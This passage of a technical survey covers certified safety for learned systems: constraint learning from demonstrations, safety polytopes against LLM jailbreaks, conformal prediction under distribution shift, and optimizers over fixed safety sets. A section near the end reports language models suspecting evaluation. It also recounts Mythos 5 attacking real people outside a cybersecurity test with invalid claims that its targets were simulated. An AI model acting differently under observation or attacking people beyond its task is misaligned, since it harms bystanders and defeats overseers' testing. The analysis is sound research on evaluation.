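The proof in the appendix contains a slip. It relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expectation using the squares of the ranges of its terms, but the proof leaves the ranges unsquared. The proof also allows each trajectory's cost to be as large as d/(1 − γ), when costs between 0 and 1 per step can't add up to more than 1/(1 − γ). With both points corrected, Hoeffding's inequality gives

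N ≥ ln(mk/β) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

The number of features drops out, and the two formulas agree only when d = 1/(1 − γ). That happens to be the case in the example above:

| Features | Discount factor | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 20,016 | 40,032 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 40,032 | 40,032 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 80,064 | 40,032 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 400,319 | 4,003,184 |

The published sample size can therefore be too small when there are few features or when costs far in the future matter. Correcting it doesn't affect the argument for the hull.

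These numbers are far larger than the insurer's 90 clean trips because the learner has to estimate an average to within a fixed margin, which takes a sample proportional to 1/ε². The theorem also assumes that the new policy's feature expectations are known. Estimating them from test drives or simulations adds a second sampling error.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a "guaranteed hull" for budgets that must hold exactly. The learner draws a confidence region around each demonstrator's estimate and keeps only the points that lie in the hull for all possible true values within those regions. With few trajectories per demonstrator, the regions are large and the guaranteed hull can be empty. It also takes a lot of computation in more than three dimensions.

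Showing that the hull is large enough to be useful takes further assumptions. Lindner and colleagues assume that each demonstrator is optimal for some reward, that these rewards come from the same distribution as the new task's reward, and that all the rewards are linear in the features. The true safe set then has a finite number of corners, and each demonstrator reveals one. If there are 100 corners, their theorem requires about 15,200 demonstrators for a 95% chance that the hull contains the best safe policy for a new task. This bound is loose, since directly maximizing each term of the sum in their proof lowers the requirement to about 740.

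If demonstrators are optimal, the learner can also once again infer what is unsafe from the routes they avoid. Suppose one demonstrator's policy differs from the others' in some direction in feature space. The demonstrator must have gained, or at least not lost, by moving in that direction, and would usually have gained more by going further. Since it stopped, policies further in that direction must be unsafe. The learner can therefore classify policies as safe, unsafe or undecided.

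Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in grid worlds and at a simulated road intersection. CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, while the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often broke the constraints. At the intersection, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the hull was small, the optimizer sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the junction. A program generated the demonstrations by optimizing under the true constraints, so they were certain to satisfy the assumption that demonstrators are safe.

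Human drivers might not all stay within the budgets. If one of the 50 demonstrators exceeds a budget by 2, the hull can contain policies that exceed it by up to 2. A policy that gives this demonstrator a weight of 10% exceeds the budget by at most 0.2. The learner can't detect the excess, because it is given neither the budgets nor labels showing which demonstrator was unsafe.

### Half-spaces inside a language model

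Researchers at ETH Zurich, including two who had worked on CoCoRL, later applied its geometry to chatbots in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, one list at each layer of the network. The method takes this internal representation at the end of a text, passes it through a small trained layer and checks the result against a set of linear limits. Each limit defines a half-space, and the region that satisfies them all is the Safety Polytope.

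Computing a convex hull is impractical for representations with thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore fit the polytope's limits to texts labelled safe or unsafe, penalizing each safe text that falls outside and each unsafe text that falls inside. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), an algorithm checks whether the representation is inside the polytope. If it isn't, the algorithm shifts it toward a nearby point inside.

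They trained a polytope for each of three models on the three attack methods that worked best against it, then tested the defence on nine methods. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary neural network to classify the same texts:

| Model | Accuracy of polytope | Accuracy of neural network | Attacks that succeed without defence | Attacks that succeed with polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 12.92% | 0.26% |
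| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, barely changed. But under many attacks the defended Ministral model wrote incoherent text, which may account for some of the blocked attacks. When Chen and colleagues used the polytope to reject requests rather than to shift representations, Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have flagged many harmless questions. The neural network classified texts more accurately than the polytope but defended the model less well when used to guide the shifts, so a certificate for classification accuracy wouldn't guarantee that the defence works.

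CoCoRL's proof doesn't apply to the polytope. In CoCoRL, costs are linear in feature expectations because both are averages over trajectories, and an agent can mix two policies by choosing one at random before it starts. The representation of a single text isn't such an average, and the midpoint between two representations need not correspond to any text. Harmfulness may still be roughly linear in the representation. Experiments on how language models encode concepts give this some support, but it is a hypothesis about trained networks that doesn't follow from the definitions.

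The two sets also differ in how they cover unfamiliar cases. The hull contains only combinations of policies known to be safe, while the polytope includes everything the labels did not rule out. CoCoRL's maximality result implies that a set extending beyond the hull has no safety guarantee without further assumptions. Shifting a representation makes this worse, because the new point may be unlike any that a reviewer has labelled. It may also lie outside the polytope, since the algorithm takes only a few optimization steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee and that existing PAC results for polytopes rest on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions.

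Uehara, Imai and colleagues simplified the polytope in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (July 2026). They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each representation using only a few active features. With these features, two half-spaces per category of harm worked best for 12 of 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, whereas Chen and colleagues had used 20 to 30 for all categories together. Accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 99.0% on the instruction-tuned version of the model but was as low as 80.6% on the base version.

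They also replaced half-spaces with cones. Each cone encloses a cluster of unsafe representations, and training adjusts its opening angle. At 90 degrees the cone becomes a half-space. With narrower cones, the safe region is whatever lies outside all of them. This region isn't convex, so it no longer resembles CoCoRL's hull as the polytope did. In a test on all categories at once, cones classified 95.6% of texts correctly and half-spaces 94.0%.

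Uehara and colleagues write that cones inherit the polytope's "robustness and utility guarantees" at 90 degrees. Those guarantees were experimental results on other models, and Uehara and colleagues didn't test cones against attacks. They ran a half-space version on 482 prompts with Qwen2-1.5B. It raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% and lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed through from 96.5% to 89.3%.

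### Certifying a learned classifier with a held-out test

Testing a finished classifier on fresh labelled cases can certify its error rates, even without a geometric proof. The test should estimate the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Uehara and colleagues' combined test set has 29,414 texts, half of them unsafe. The half-spaces missed 5.2% of the unsafe texts and flagged 6.8% of the safe ones. If the texts were independent draws that were not used to design the classifier, the binomial formula would give a miss rate of at most about 5.6% and a false-alarm rate of at most about 7.3%, each with 99% confidence.

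If an engineer compares four classifiers on the test set and certifies the best, the formula must use β/4 to keep the same overall confidence. Several answers to the same question carry less information than answers to different questions. The certified miss rate is an average over the mix of harms in the dataset, and the accuracy of the half-spaces varied by harm, from 86.6% for controversial political topics to 95.5% for hate speech.

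A system that shifts representations needs a different test because it outputs text. Reviewers would have to judge its answers to a fresh sample of prompts. If none of 459 answers were harmful, they could certify with 99% confidence that at most 1% of its answers to prompts of that kind would be harmful. This claim is weaker than CoCoRL's, which covers every policy in the hull, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about geometry.

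### Human driving data and strict safety levels

Held-out tests and scenario bounds can certify moderate failure rates from human data, but driving requires much lower ones. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) examined how low a failure rate current methods can certify. An autonomous car typically predicts a region that each nearby car will stay inside for the next few seconds, then plans a path around that region. If the prediction fails in one ten-second window out of 1,000, it fails about once every three hours. Cheng et al. argue for a failure probability below 10⁻⁸, because they estimate that human drivers already achieve better than 10⁻⁷.

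The data came from drone footage of German highways. For each test trajectory, the study selected training trajectories that started almost identically in similar traffic, and it assumed that the predictor was given the driver's intended lane. Both choices favour the methods under test. For the scenario approach, the study computed the convex hull of the matching trajectories and its certified violation probability, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 depending on the situation. New trajectories left the predicted regions about 5% of the time, whereas the bounds allowed 14%. The certificates were therefore valid but more than six orders of magnitude too weak for the target.

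With 40,000 matching trajectories, they reached a violation probability of about 10⁻⁴ before the computation became too slow. A better algorithm would hardly improve on this, because even for a region fixed in advance, 40,000 trajectories without a violation give an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ on the violation probability at 99% confidence.

Methods that assume a distribution can report smaller violation probabilities, but these are inaccurate. Gaussian models matched the data down to a violation probability of about 1%, but below that they underestimated rare behaviour, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Their regions were also too wide to be practical. At a nominal level of about 10⁻⁷, the region for one car extended into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard for anyone to drive alongside. Cheng and colleagues also tried regions that contain a chosen share of the training trajectories.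 The smallest level at which these were accurate was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend continued, reaching 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of recorded driving; all the vehicles in the United States covered about five trillion in 2018.

A limit of 10⁻⁸ may be too strict. A car that leaves its predicted region causes a crash only if another vehicle is in the way, so the rate of failed predictions can be higher than the rate of crashes. A simple upper bound also requires far less data than an accurate prediction for every traffic situation. Certifying 10⁻⁸ on average for one fixed rule requires about 460 million independent ten-second windows without a violation, or about 130 million kilometres at 100 km/h. But a rule that no car breaks over that distance may well produce regions too wide to plan around.

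Calibrating on dangerous situations, as Luo and colleagues did for their driver-warning system, doesn't by itself reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose one window in 100,000 is dangerous. For an overall miss rate of 10⁻⁸, the system may miss at most one dangerous situation in 1,000. Certifying that at 99% confidence takes 4,603 dangerous situations without a miss, and collecting them on the road takes about 460 million windows, as before. The approach saves data only if engineers can create dangerous situations deliberately, on a test track or in a simulator, and if people behave there as they do on the road.

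Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining several independent components, such as a camera and a radar. Cheng and colleagues doubt that this would work for predicting people, because every predictor would fail together when a driver swerves without warning. They propose relying instead on rules of interaction that drivers must follow, for example that a driver who appears to yield to a merging car may not then speed up and hit it. Such rules could exclude dangerous behaviour that is too rare to appear in any realistic sample. The guarantee would then hold only for drivers who obey the rules, and showing that nearly all drivers do would require data on the same rare events.

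## When deployment data differ from the sample, from 2019

Suppose the insurer calibrates its safety set in a mild region, where 10% of safe trips are on icy roads, and then starts selling policies further north, where 40% are. After this distribution shift, new trips are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the old certificate doesn't apply.

The guarantee the insurer can give instead depends on what it knows about the shift. If it knows how much more common each kind of trip is in the north, it can reweight its old trips. If it knows only an upper limit on the size of the shift, it can keep the old set and lower the coverage it promises. If it knows nothing in advance, it can adjust its threshold after each trip, provided it then finds out whether the set was right. The shifts considered here have outside causes, such as weather or a new market, so they don't depend on where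 the insurer draws its limits.

### Reweighting old trips

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapted conformal prediction to cases where the mix of conditions changes but behaviour under given conditions does not. For the insurer, this means that safe drivers behave the same way on ice in both regions, but the north has more ice. Each trip gets a weight w, the frequency of its conditions in the north divided by their frequency in the old region. This is 0.4/0.1, or 4, for an icy trip and 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, for a dry one. Only the proportions matter, so we can count each dry trip once and each icy trip six times.

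To derive the method, suppose someone shuffles the n old trips together with the new one and asks which is new. Without a shift, all n + 1 trips are equally likely. With a shift, the probability of an arrangement in which trip i is the new one equals the product of the old probabilities of all n + 1 trips, multiplied by w(x_i), where x_i stands for the conditions of trip i. The product is the same for every i, so trip i is the new one with probability

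w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_{n+1})).

The threshold is then the lowest score such that trips scoring at or below it account for at least 1 − α of the total weight. The new trip's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. With equal weights, this gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

Suppose there are 198 calibration trips, 178 dry and 20 icy, and α = 5%. The eight highest scores, in descending order, come from trips that were icy, icy, dry, icy, icy, icy, dry and icy. The ordinary threshold is the 190th smallest score, which excludes all eight. Based on these trips, the set rejects an estimated 30% of safe icy trips and 1.1% of safe dry ones. In the north, it would reject 12.7% of all safe trips.

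The weights of the recorded trips add up to 178 + 120 = 298. If the new trip is dry, the total is 299, and trips with a combined weight of up to 14.95 may lie above the threshold. The new trip takes up 1 of this, which leaves room for the three highest-scoring recorded trips (6 + 6 + 1 = 13), so the threshold is the 195th smallest score. If the new trip is icy, the total is 304 and the limit is 15.2. The new trip takes up 6, which leaves room for only one recorded trip, so the threshold is the 197th smallest score.

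These thresholds are more cautious than necessary. Judging by the same trips, they would reject about 2.3% of safe trips in the north, when 5% is allowed. Tibshirani and colleagues note that this excess has no useful general limit, because a single heavily weighted case can move the threshold a long way. A new trip with a weight of 16 would exceed 5% of the total by itself, and the set would then have to include every trip in those conditions. Conditions that never occur in the old region, such as deep snow, have no finite weight.

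Uneven weights also make the threshold less reliable, because it depends mainly on the few heavy trips. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(w(x_1) + … + w(x_n))² / (w(x_1)² + … + w(x_n)²).

For the insurer, this is 298²/898, so the 198 trips are equivalent to about 99 equally weighted ones. If only two of the 198 trips had been icy, and half of all trips in the north were icy, they would be equivalent to about eight.

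With only two kinds of road, the insurer could calibrate separately on dry and icy trips instead of using weights, since a change in the mix doesn't affect the failure rate within each group. Weights are more useful when conditions vary continuously, as temperature does, or when there are too many combinations of conditions to treat separately.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They aimed for 90% coverage and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. They created a shift by resampling the test cases so that some values of two of the five inputs became more common.

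| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Estimated weights | Shifted | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting than without it. Coverage of the unweighted method on unshifted data varied by almost the same amount when the number of cases was cut to the weighted method's effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample explains the difference.

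Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from deployment, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant. This requires only the conditions of the new trips, not their outcomes, so the insurer could estimate the weights with a weather record. The experiment was favourable to this method because one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the artificial shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of coming from deployment, which would have made its weight infinite, so they limited the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

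A weather record can't show whether northern drivers behave differently on ice, and if they do, the weights are wrong. The calculation also requires the deployment distribution to be fixed in advance and independent of the calibration sample, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. It therefore doesn't cover shifts caused by updating a policy on that sample.

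Angelopoulos and colleagues use similar weights for label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. One example is a rise in the share of unsafe trips. A threshold calibrated only on safe trips, or only on unsafe ones, needs no correction for this shift because its calculation doesn't use the ratio of safe to unsafe trips.

### The total variation penalty

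Often nobody knows the weights, but there may be reason to think the shift is small. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the insurer's set has violation probability V in the old region, its violation probability in the north is at most V + d.

For any fixed set, a safe trip falling outside it is a single event, so by the definition of d its probabilities in the two regions differ by at most d. This holds for every possible set, including whichever one the sample produces. An average coverage of 1 − α therefore becomes 1 − α − d, and a certificate that V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β becomes one that V ≤ ε + d with the same confidence. The same penalty applies to PAC bounds, conformal thresholds and scenario programs.

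To keep a 5% limit despite a shift of 3 percentage points, the insurer has to certify 2% in the old region. For a box fixed in advance, this takes 228 clean trips instead of 90 at 99% confidence. If the shift is 5 points or more, no number of old trips is enough.

The penalty can be much larger than the actual increase in violation probability. If icy trips go from 10% to 40% of the total, the shift of 30 points raises the bound on the violation probability from 5% to 35%. But no kind of trip has become more than four times as common, so the violation probability is at most 20%. Limiting how many times more common any situation can become is particularly useful for rare failures. For the target of 10⁻⁸ that Cheng and colleagues proposed for predicting other cars, a total variation distance of only 0.001% would raise the bound about a thousandfold, whereas a guarantee that no situation had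 become more than twice as common would only double it.

### Gradual drift

The insurer's old trips may not all come from one distribution either, because traffic changes from month to month. Rina Foygel Barber and others extended conformal prediction to this situation. *JAWS* (2022), a paper on auditing predictions under covariate shift, describes their work as an extension to "unknown violations of the exchangeability assumption" that uses fixed weights. The insurer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration trip before looking at the data, usually higher for recent trips, and gives the new trip a weight of 1. Let u_i be trip i's share of the total weight. Coverage is then at least

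1 − α − (u_1 d_1 + … + u_n d_n),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the data as they are and the data with trip i and the new trip swapped.

In any list of n + 1 scores, those above the weighted threshold hold at most a share α of the weight. We can pick a trip at random, with probabilities equal to the weight shares, and swap it with the new one. If swapping did not change the distribution, the new trip would be equivalent to a weighted random draw from the list, so its score would be above the threshold with probability at most α. But swapping with trip i can change any probability by up to d_i, so the bound becomes α plus the weighted average of these distances. For independent trips, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distribution that produced trip i and today's distribution.

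Suppose the insurer logged one safe trip a day for 198 days, and the distance from today's distribution grows by 0.01 percentage points for each day into the past. Discounting older trips lowers the penalty but also the effective sample size:

| Weight lost per day of age | Loss of guaranteed coverage | Effective number of trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 points | 198 |
| 1% | 1.4 points | 151 |
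| 3% | 0.6 points | 65 |
| 5% | 0.4 points | 39 |

The last option is useless at α = 5%, because the new trip holds just over 5% of the total weight and the set must include everything. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) notes that the approach also works with nonsymmetric algorithms, whose results depend on the order of the data. The insurer can therefore favour recent trips when fitting its model as well as when setting the threshold.

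### Small movements and large ones

Total variation distance ignores how far a score has moved. If every trip's score rose by a tiny amount, the distance could be large, even though raising the threshold by the same amount would fully correct for the change. In 2025 Liviu Aolaritei and others proposed a version of conformal prediction based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. It allows all scores to move by up to a parameter r, and a share of them, set by a second parameter ρ, to move by any amount.

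The correction is to calibrate at α − ρ instead of α and then add r to the threshold. To see why, pair each new score with an old one so that at least 1 − ρ of the pairs differ by at most r. A new score can exceed the raised threshold only if its partner exceeds the original threshold or the pair is one of the exceptions. These have probabilities of at most α − ρ and ρ, which add up to α. With 198 calibration trips, α = 5% and ρ = 2%, the insurer would take the 194th smallest score and add r. (The published formula is slightly more cautious and starts from the 195th.)

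If r is zero, only the total variation penalty remains. If ρ is zero, r limits the largest distance that any score moves, called the ∞-Wasserstein distance. A bound on the ordinary Wasserstein distance, which also appears in penalties for scenario certificates, limits only the average movement, so a few scores could still move a long way.

### Justifying a bound on the shift

Sometimes the cause of a shift limits its size. If at most 2% of next year's trips will involve a new type of vehicle, and the rest will be like this year's, the total variation distance is at most 2%. If engineers know that a replacement speed sensor reads within 1 km/h of the old one, they can use 1 km/h as r.

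Bounding the total variation distance from data alone is much harder. When speeds are continuous, no finite sample from the north can prove that the distance is small. The northern distribution might consist of a very large but finite list of exact speeds, each with probability zero in the old region. The sample would then look like one from the old region, even though the distance would be 100%.

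For a threshold on a score, the insurer only needs to compare the old and northern probabilities of scoring above each value, and it can use data to bound the largest gap between them. By a standard inequality, m independent safe trips from the north determine the northern probabilities to within √(ln(2/β)/(2m)). To get this down to one percentage point with 99% confidence, the insurer would need about 26,500 northern trips, even if it knew the old distribution exactly. But with only 90 such trips, all inside its fixed box, it could ignore the old data and certify directly that at most 5% of safe northern trips fall outside the box. Estimating the distance is therefore rarely worthwhile when labelled deployment cases are available. Without them, a bound has to come from knowledge about the cause of the shift.

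### Planning with synthetic data

A robot that moves between environments needs a way to estimate the shift quickly. In *When Environments Shift* (February 2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues proposed doing this with a generative model. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, captures how the behaviour of other vehicles varies between environments. They train a diffusion model (the kind used in many image generators) to produce realistic prediction errors for any value of this quantity. The robot measures the current value, generates a synthetic calibration sample and uses it to set a conformal threshold. It then adds a correction for the difference between synthetic and real errors, and plans a path that avoids every position the other vehicles might occupy.

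The score for each run is the largest scaled prediction error over all vehicles, times and look-ahead distances, so one threshold covers the entire run. If the correction is large enough and the planner always finds a path, the run is free of collisions with probability at least 1 − α.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor, where the robot had to get past two other vehicles. The target was 90% coverage. Across ten test environments, the other vehicles' destinations shifted sideways by increasing amounts. The diffusion model was trained on five of these environments. Four of the remaining five lay between environments it had seen. They compared an uncorrected threshold from the original data, an uncorrected threshold from synthetic data, and two corrected thresholds.

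Both uncorrected versions led to collisions when the robot planned its whole path at the start. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage had fallen below the target, so a low collision count is only weak evidence that the prediction regions are valid. Both corrected versions kept coverage at the 90% target and had almost no collisions in any of the ten environments. Planning took 42 milliseconds per step without synthetic data and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle updates its controls every eighth of a second, so the slower runs may not keep up.

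The certificate's reliability depends on the estimate of the remaining shift. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of this shift without prior knowledge, and suggest several ways to estimate it. If a few runs from the new environment are available, they compare those with the synthetic data. Otherwise they pool runs from the most similar environments they have seen, which assumes that behaviour changes smoothly from one environment to the next. Neither estimate can rule out a rare, large error missing from the runs.

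One of the corrected versions instead uses a theoretical bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, a kind of average movement, but the correction needs a limit on the largest movement. A bound of b on the 2-Wasserstein distance guarantees only that a share of at most (b/r)² of the scores moves further than r. To keep this share to 2%, r would have to be about seven times b, and the threshold would also need the adjustment for ρ = 2%. Rahaman and colleagues add only b, so the proof doesn't support the stated 90% guarantee for that version. This doesn't change the simulation results.

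### Adaptive conformal inference

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a method that needs no knowledge of the shift at all. Adaptive conformal inference lets the failure rate used for calibration vary over time. Call it α_t for case t, and let err_t be 1 if case t falls outside the set and 0 if it doesn't. After each case, the method updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target and γ is the step size. A miss lowers α_t, which enlarges the set, and a success raises it slightly. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.02, each miss lowers the level by 1.9 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.1, so 19 successes cancel out one miss.

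The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T cases, all the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − total number of misses).

Dividing by γT and rearranging, we get

average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When it is 0 or below, the set includes everything, so there are no misses and the level rises. When it is 1 or above, the set includes nothing, so every case is a miss and the level falls. With a starting level of 0.05, a step size of γ = 0.02 and T = 1,000, the right-hand side is at most 0.97/20 in size, so the average miss rate is within 4.85 percentage points of the target.

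Almost all of that margin is below the target miss rate, where it is harmless. The average miss rate exceeds the target only if the level has fallen, and the level can't fall by more than 0.05 + 0.02. After 1,000 cases, the average miss rate is at most 5.35%, although it could be as low as 0.15%. The proof makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so the result holds even if the distribution changes after every case.

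The long-run guarantee holds for bad models too, because its proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores or the probability of any single miss. A rule that repeatedly admitted everything for 19 trips and nothing on the twentieth would also have a 5% miss rate in the long run, even though it would reject every twentieth safe trip. Rahaman and colleagues similarly criticize motion planners that use adaptive methods because the planners' guarantees hold on average over time but don't ensure safety at each point.

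Misses can also cluster. Suppose 450 easy trips in a row all fall inside the set. The level rises from 5% to 50%, which makes the set very tight. If the weather then worsens, the next 27 safe trips could all fall outside before the level drops below zero. The average miss rate over all 477 trips would be 5.7%, which is consistent with the theorem, but a driver who started when the weather worsened would have had a false alarm on all 27 trips. A smaller step size slows the tightening, but the set takes longer to recover. With a larger step size of 0.1, a single miss takes the level from 5% to below zero, and the set must include everything on the next trip.

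The method also requires feedback on whether each case was a miss before it handles the next one. A self-driving car can check its predictions of other cars within seconds by tracking where they go. The insurer would need someone to determine whether each rejected trip was safe, which may take days. Sometimes the feedback never comes, for example when an AI system causes harm that no one notices. If one miss can destroy the vehicle, there may be no later cases to average over.

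### When a model suspects a test

For language models, shifts between testing and deployment can be especially hard to measure. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, test runs may not be exchangeable with real use.

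Suppose that reviewers find no harm in 459 independent test runs, enough to put an upper limit of 1% on the rate of harm with 99% confidence. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only about 18 show how it behaves when it doesn't. With those 18 runs alone, the upper limit is 22.6% at the same confidence. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, the higher limit is the one that applies to most users, and lowering it to 1% would take about 11,500 test runs.

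The 96% doesn't show that the model behaves worse in real use, or even that real use differs from the tests. A model may consider a possibility without believing it, and it may raise the same possibility in ordinary conversations. If it did so in 96% of those too, the figure would be no evidence of a shift, but if it did so in 10%, the total variation distance between test runs and real ones would be at least 86 percentage points. The penalty would then make any certificate from the tests useless, unless separate evidence showed that suspicion doesn't affect behaviour.

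Such evidence is scarce. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audit of the model, which used tools for reading the model's internal states. The audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of this awareness on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August before the model's release, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

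Test awareness could also make test results look worse than real behaviour, if a model takes more risks when it thinks nothing is real. This came up after Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack real people outside the exercise during an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, and it means test awareness weakens the evidence from clean records more than the evidence from failures.

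Reweighting would require knowing the rate of suspicion in real use and assuming that a model with a given level of suspicion behaves the same in both settings. Developers can avoid both by sampling real conversations at random and reviewing them afterwards. If they review 459 and find no harm in any, the 1% limit applies to real use whatever the model suspected, as long as the mix of users stays the same and the reviewers can recognize harm.

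## When an optimizer searches a fixed safety set, 2022 to 2026

The shifts in the previous section had outside causes, but an optimizer causes a shift itself by selecting cases to suit a goal instead of drawing them at random. Suppose a haulage firm builds the insurer's box into a route planner, a program that sets how fast a lorry travels and how hard it brakes. Reviewers judge a random sample of trips from inside the box and certify that at most 5% of such trips are unsafe. The planner then searches the box for the trip that arrives soonest. The certificate doesn't limit the chance that this trip is unsafe, and fast trips are more likely than most to be unsafe.

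### The best of fourteen trips

Limiting how strongly the planner selects also limits the risk. Suppose the planner still picks at random but favours some trips, and no kind of trip becomes more than κ times as common as in the reviewers' sample. Unsafe trips had a total probability of at most ε under the original distribution, so the planner picks one with probability at most κε. A planner that picks at random from the fastest tenth of trips has κ = 10, so with ε = 5%, up to half of its trips could be unsafe.

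Now suppose the planner draws m independent trips from inside the box and keeps the fastest. The trip it keeps can be unsafe only if at least one of the m is unsafe, which has probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)^m.

For ε = 5% and m = 14, this is 51%. The first bound also applies, with κ = m, but gives only 70%.

| Trips compared | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
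| 14 | 51% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The planner reaches these figures if every unsafe trip is faster than every safe one. If speed is unrelated to safety, the risk stays at ε. The firm can't determine from the certificate which case applies.

The firm could compensate by certifying a smaller ε. Keeping the risk of the chosen trip at 5% requires (1 − ε)^m ≥ 0.95, which multiplies the number of clean trials needed by m. At 99% confidence, the firm would need 1,257 clean trials for the best of 14 trips and about 89,800 for the best of 1,000, compared with 90 for a single random trip. Reviewing the planner's final choices instead would take only 90 trials, each with a new batch of candidates.

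As m grows, the bound approaches 100%, and an unrestricted search has no bound below 100%. A single unsafe trip is enough to make the search return an unsafe result if that trip is the fastest in the box, even if random sampling would never find it.

### Optimizing over a learned constraint

Engineers run into this problem when the true constraint is a simulation too slow to run inside an optimizer. They train a model to imitate the simulation and optimize over the model instead. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* that optimizers move to extreme points, so small errors in the model can lead them to decisions that violate the true constraint. They propose a conformal interval for the true value of the constrained quantity, such as a reactor's output. The optimizer may choose a decision only if the whole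 interval is in the permitted range. According to their theorem, such a decision meets the true constraint with probability at least 1 − α.

The theorem needs an assumption described in the paper as mild. Given whether a decision truly meets the constraint, whether the program accepts it must be independent of whether the interval contains its true value. But for a decision that breaks the constraint, these two events can't happen together, because an interval that contains the true, forbidden value is partly forbidden, and the program then rejects the decision. Events that can't happen together are independent only if one of them has probability zero. The interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, so the assumption implies that the program never accepts a forbidden decision, which is stronger than the theorem's own conclusion.

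Assuming independence only for decisions that meet the constraint isn't enough, even without optimization. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 random decisions break the constraint and α = 5%. The intervals may miss the true value for 450 of these, and the program may accept all 450. If it also accepts all 1,000 decisions that meet the constraint, 31% of the accepted decisions break it. Ovalle and colleagues report that their method consistently met its targets in experiments, so the gap in the theory need not cause failures.

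Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove that coverage of random points puts no limit on how often the optimizer's choice fails. In their example, two quantities u and v lie between 0 and 1, and the true rule is u + v ≤ 1. The learned rule ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error at any point is u. For 90% coverage of random points, the conformal margin is about 0.9, which tightens the learned rule to v ≤ 0.1. Suppose every user wants v as large as possible, and some also want a large u while the rest want a small one. The optimizer returns (1, 0.1) for users who want a large u, which breaks the true rule, and (0, 0.1) for the rest, which satisfies it. The failure rate is therefore the share of users who want a large u, which can be anything from 0% to 100%, and raising the coverage level doesn't change it.

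In this example, raising the coverage level makes each violation smaller. The sum exceeds its limit by about 0.1 at 90% coverage and by 0.01 at 99%, so a user who can tolerate a small excess would be safe. In general, though, coverage limits how often the model's error exceeds the margin but not by how much, so the excess at the optimizer's choice can be large.

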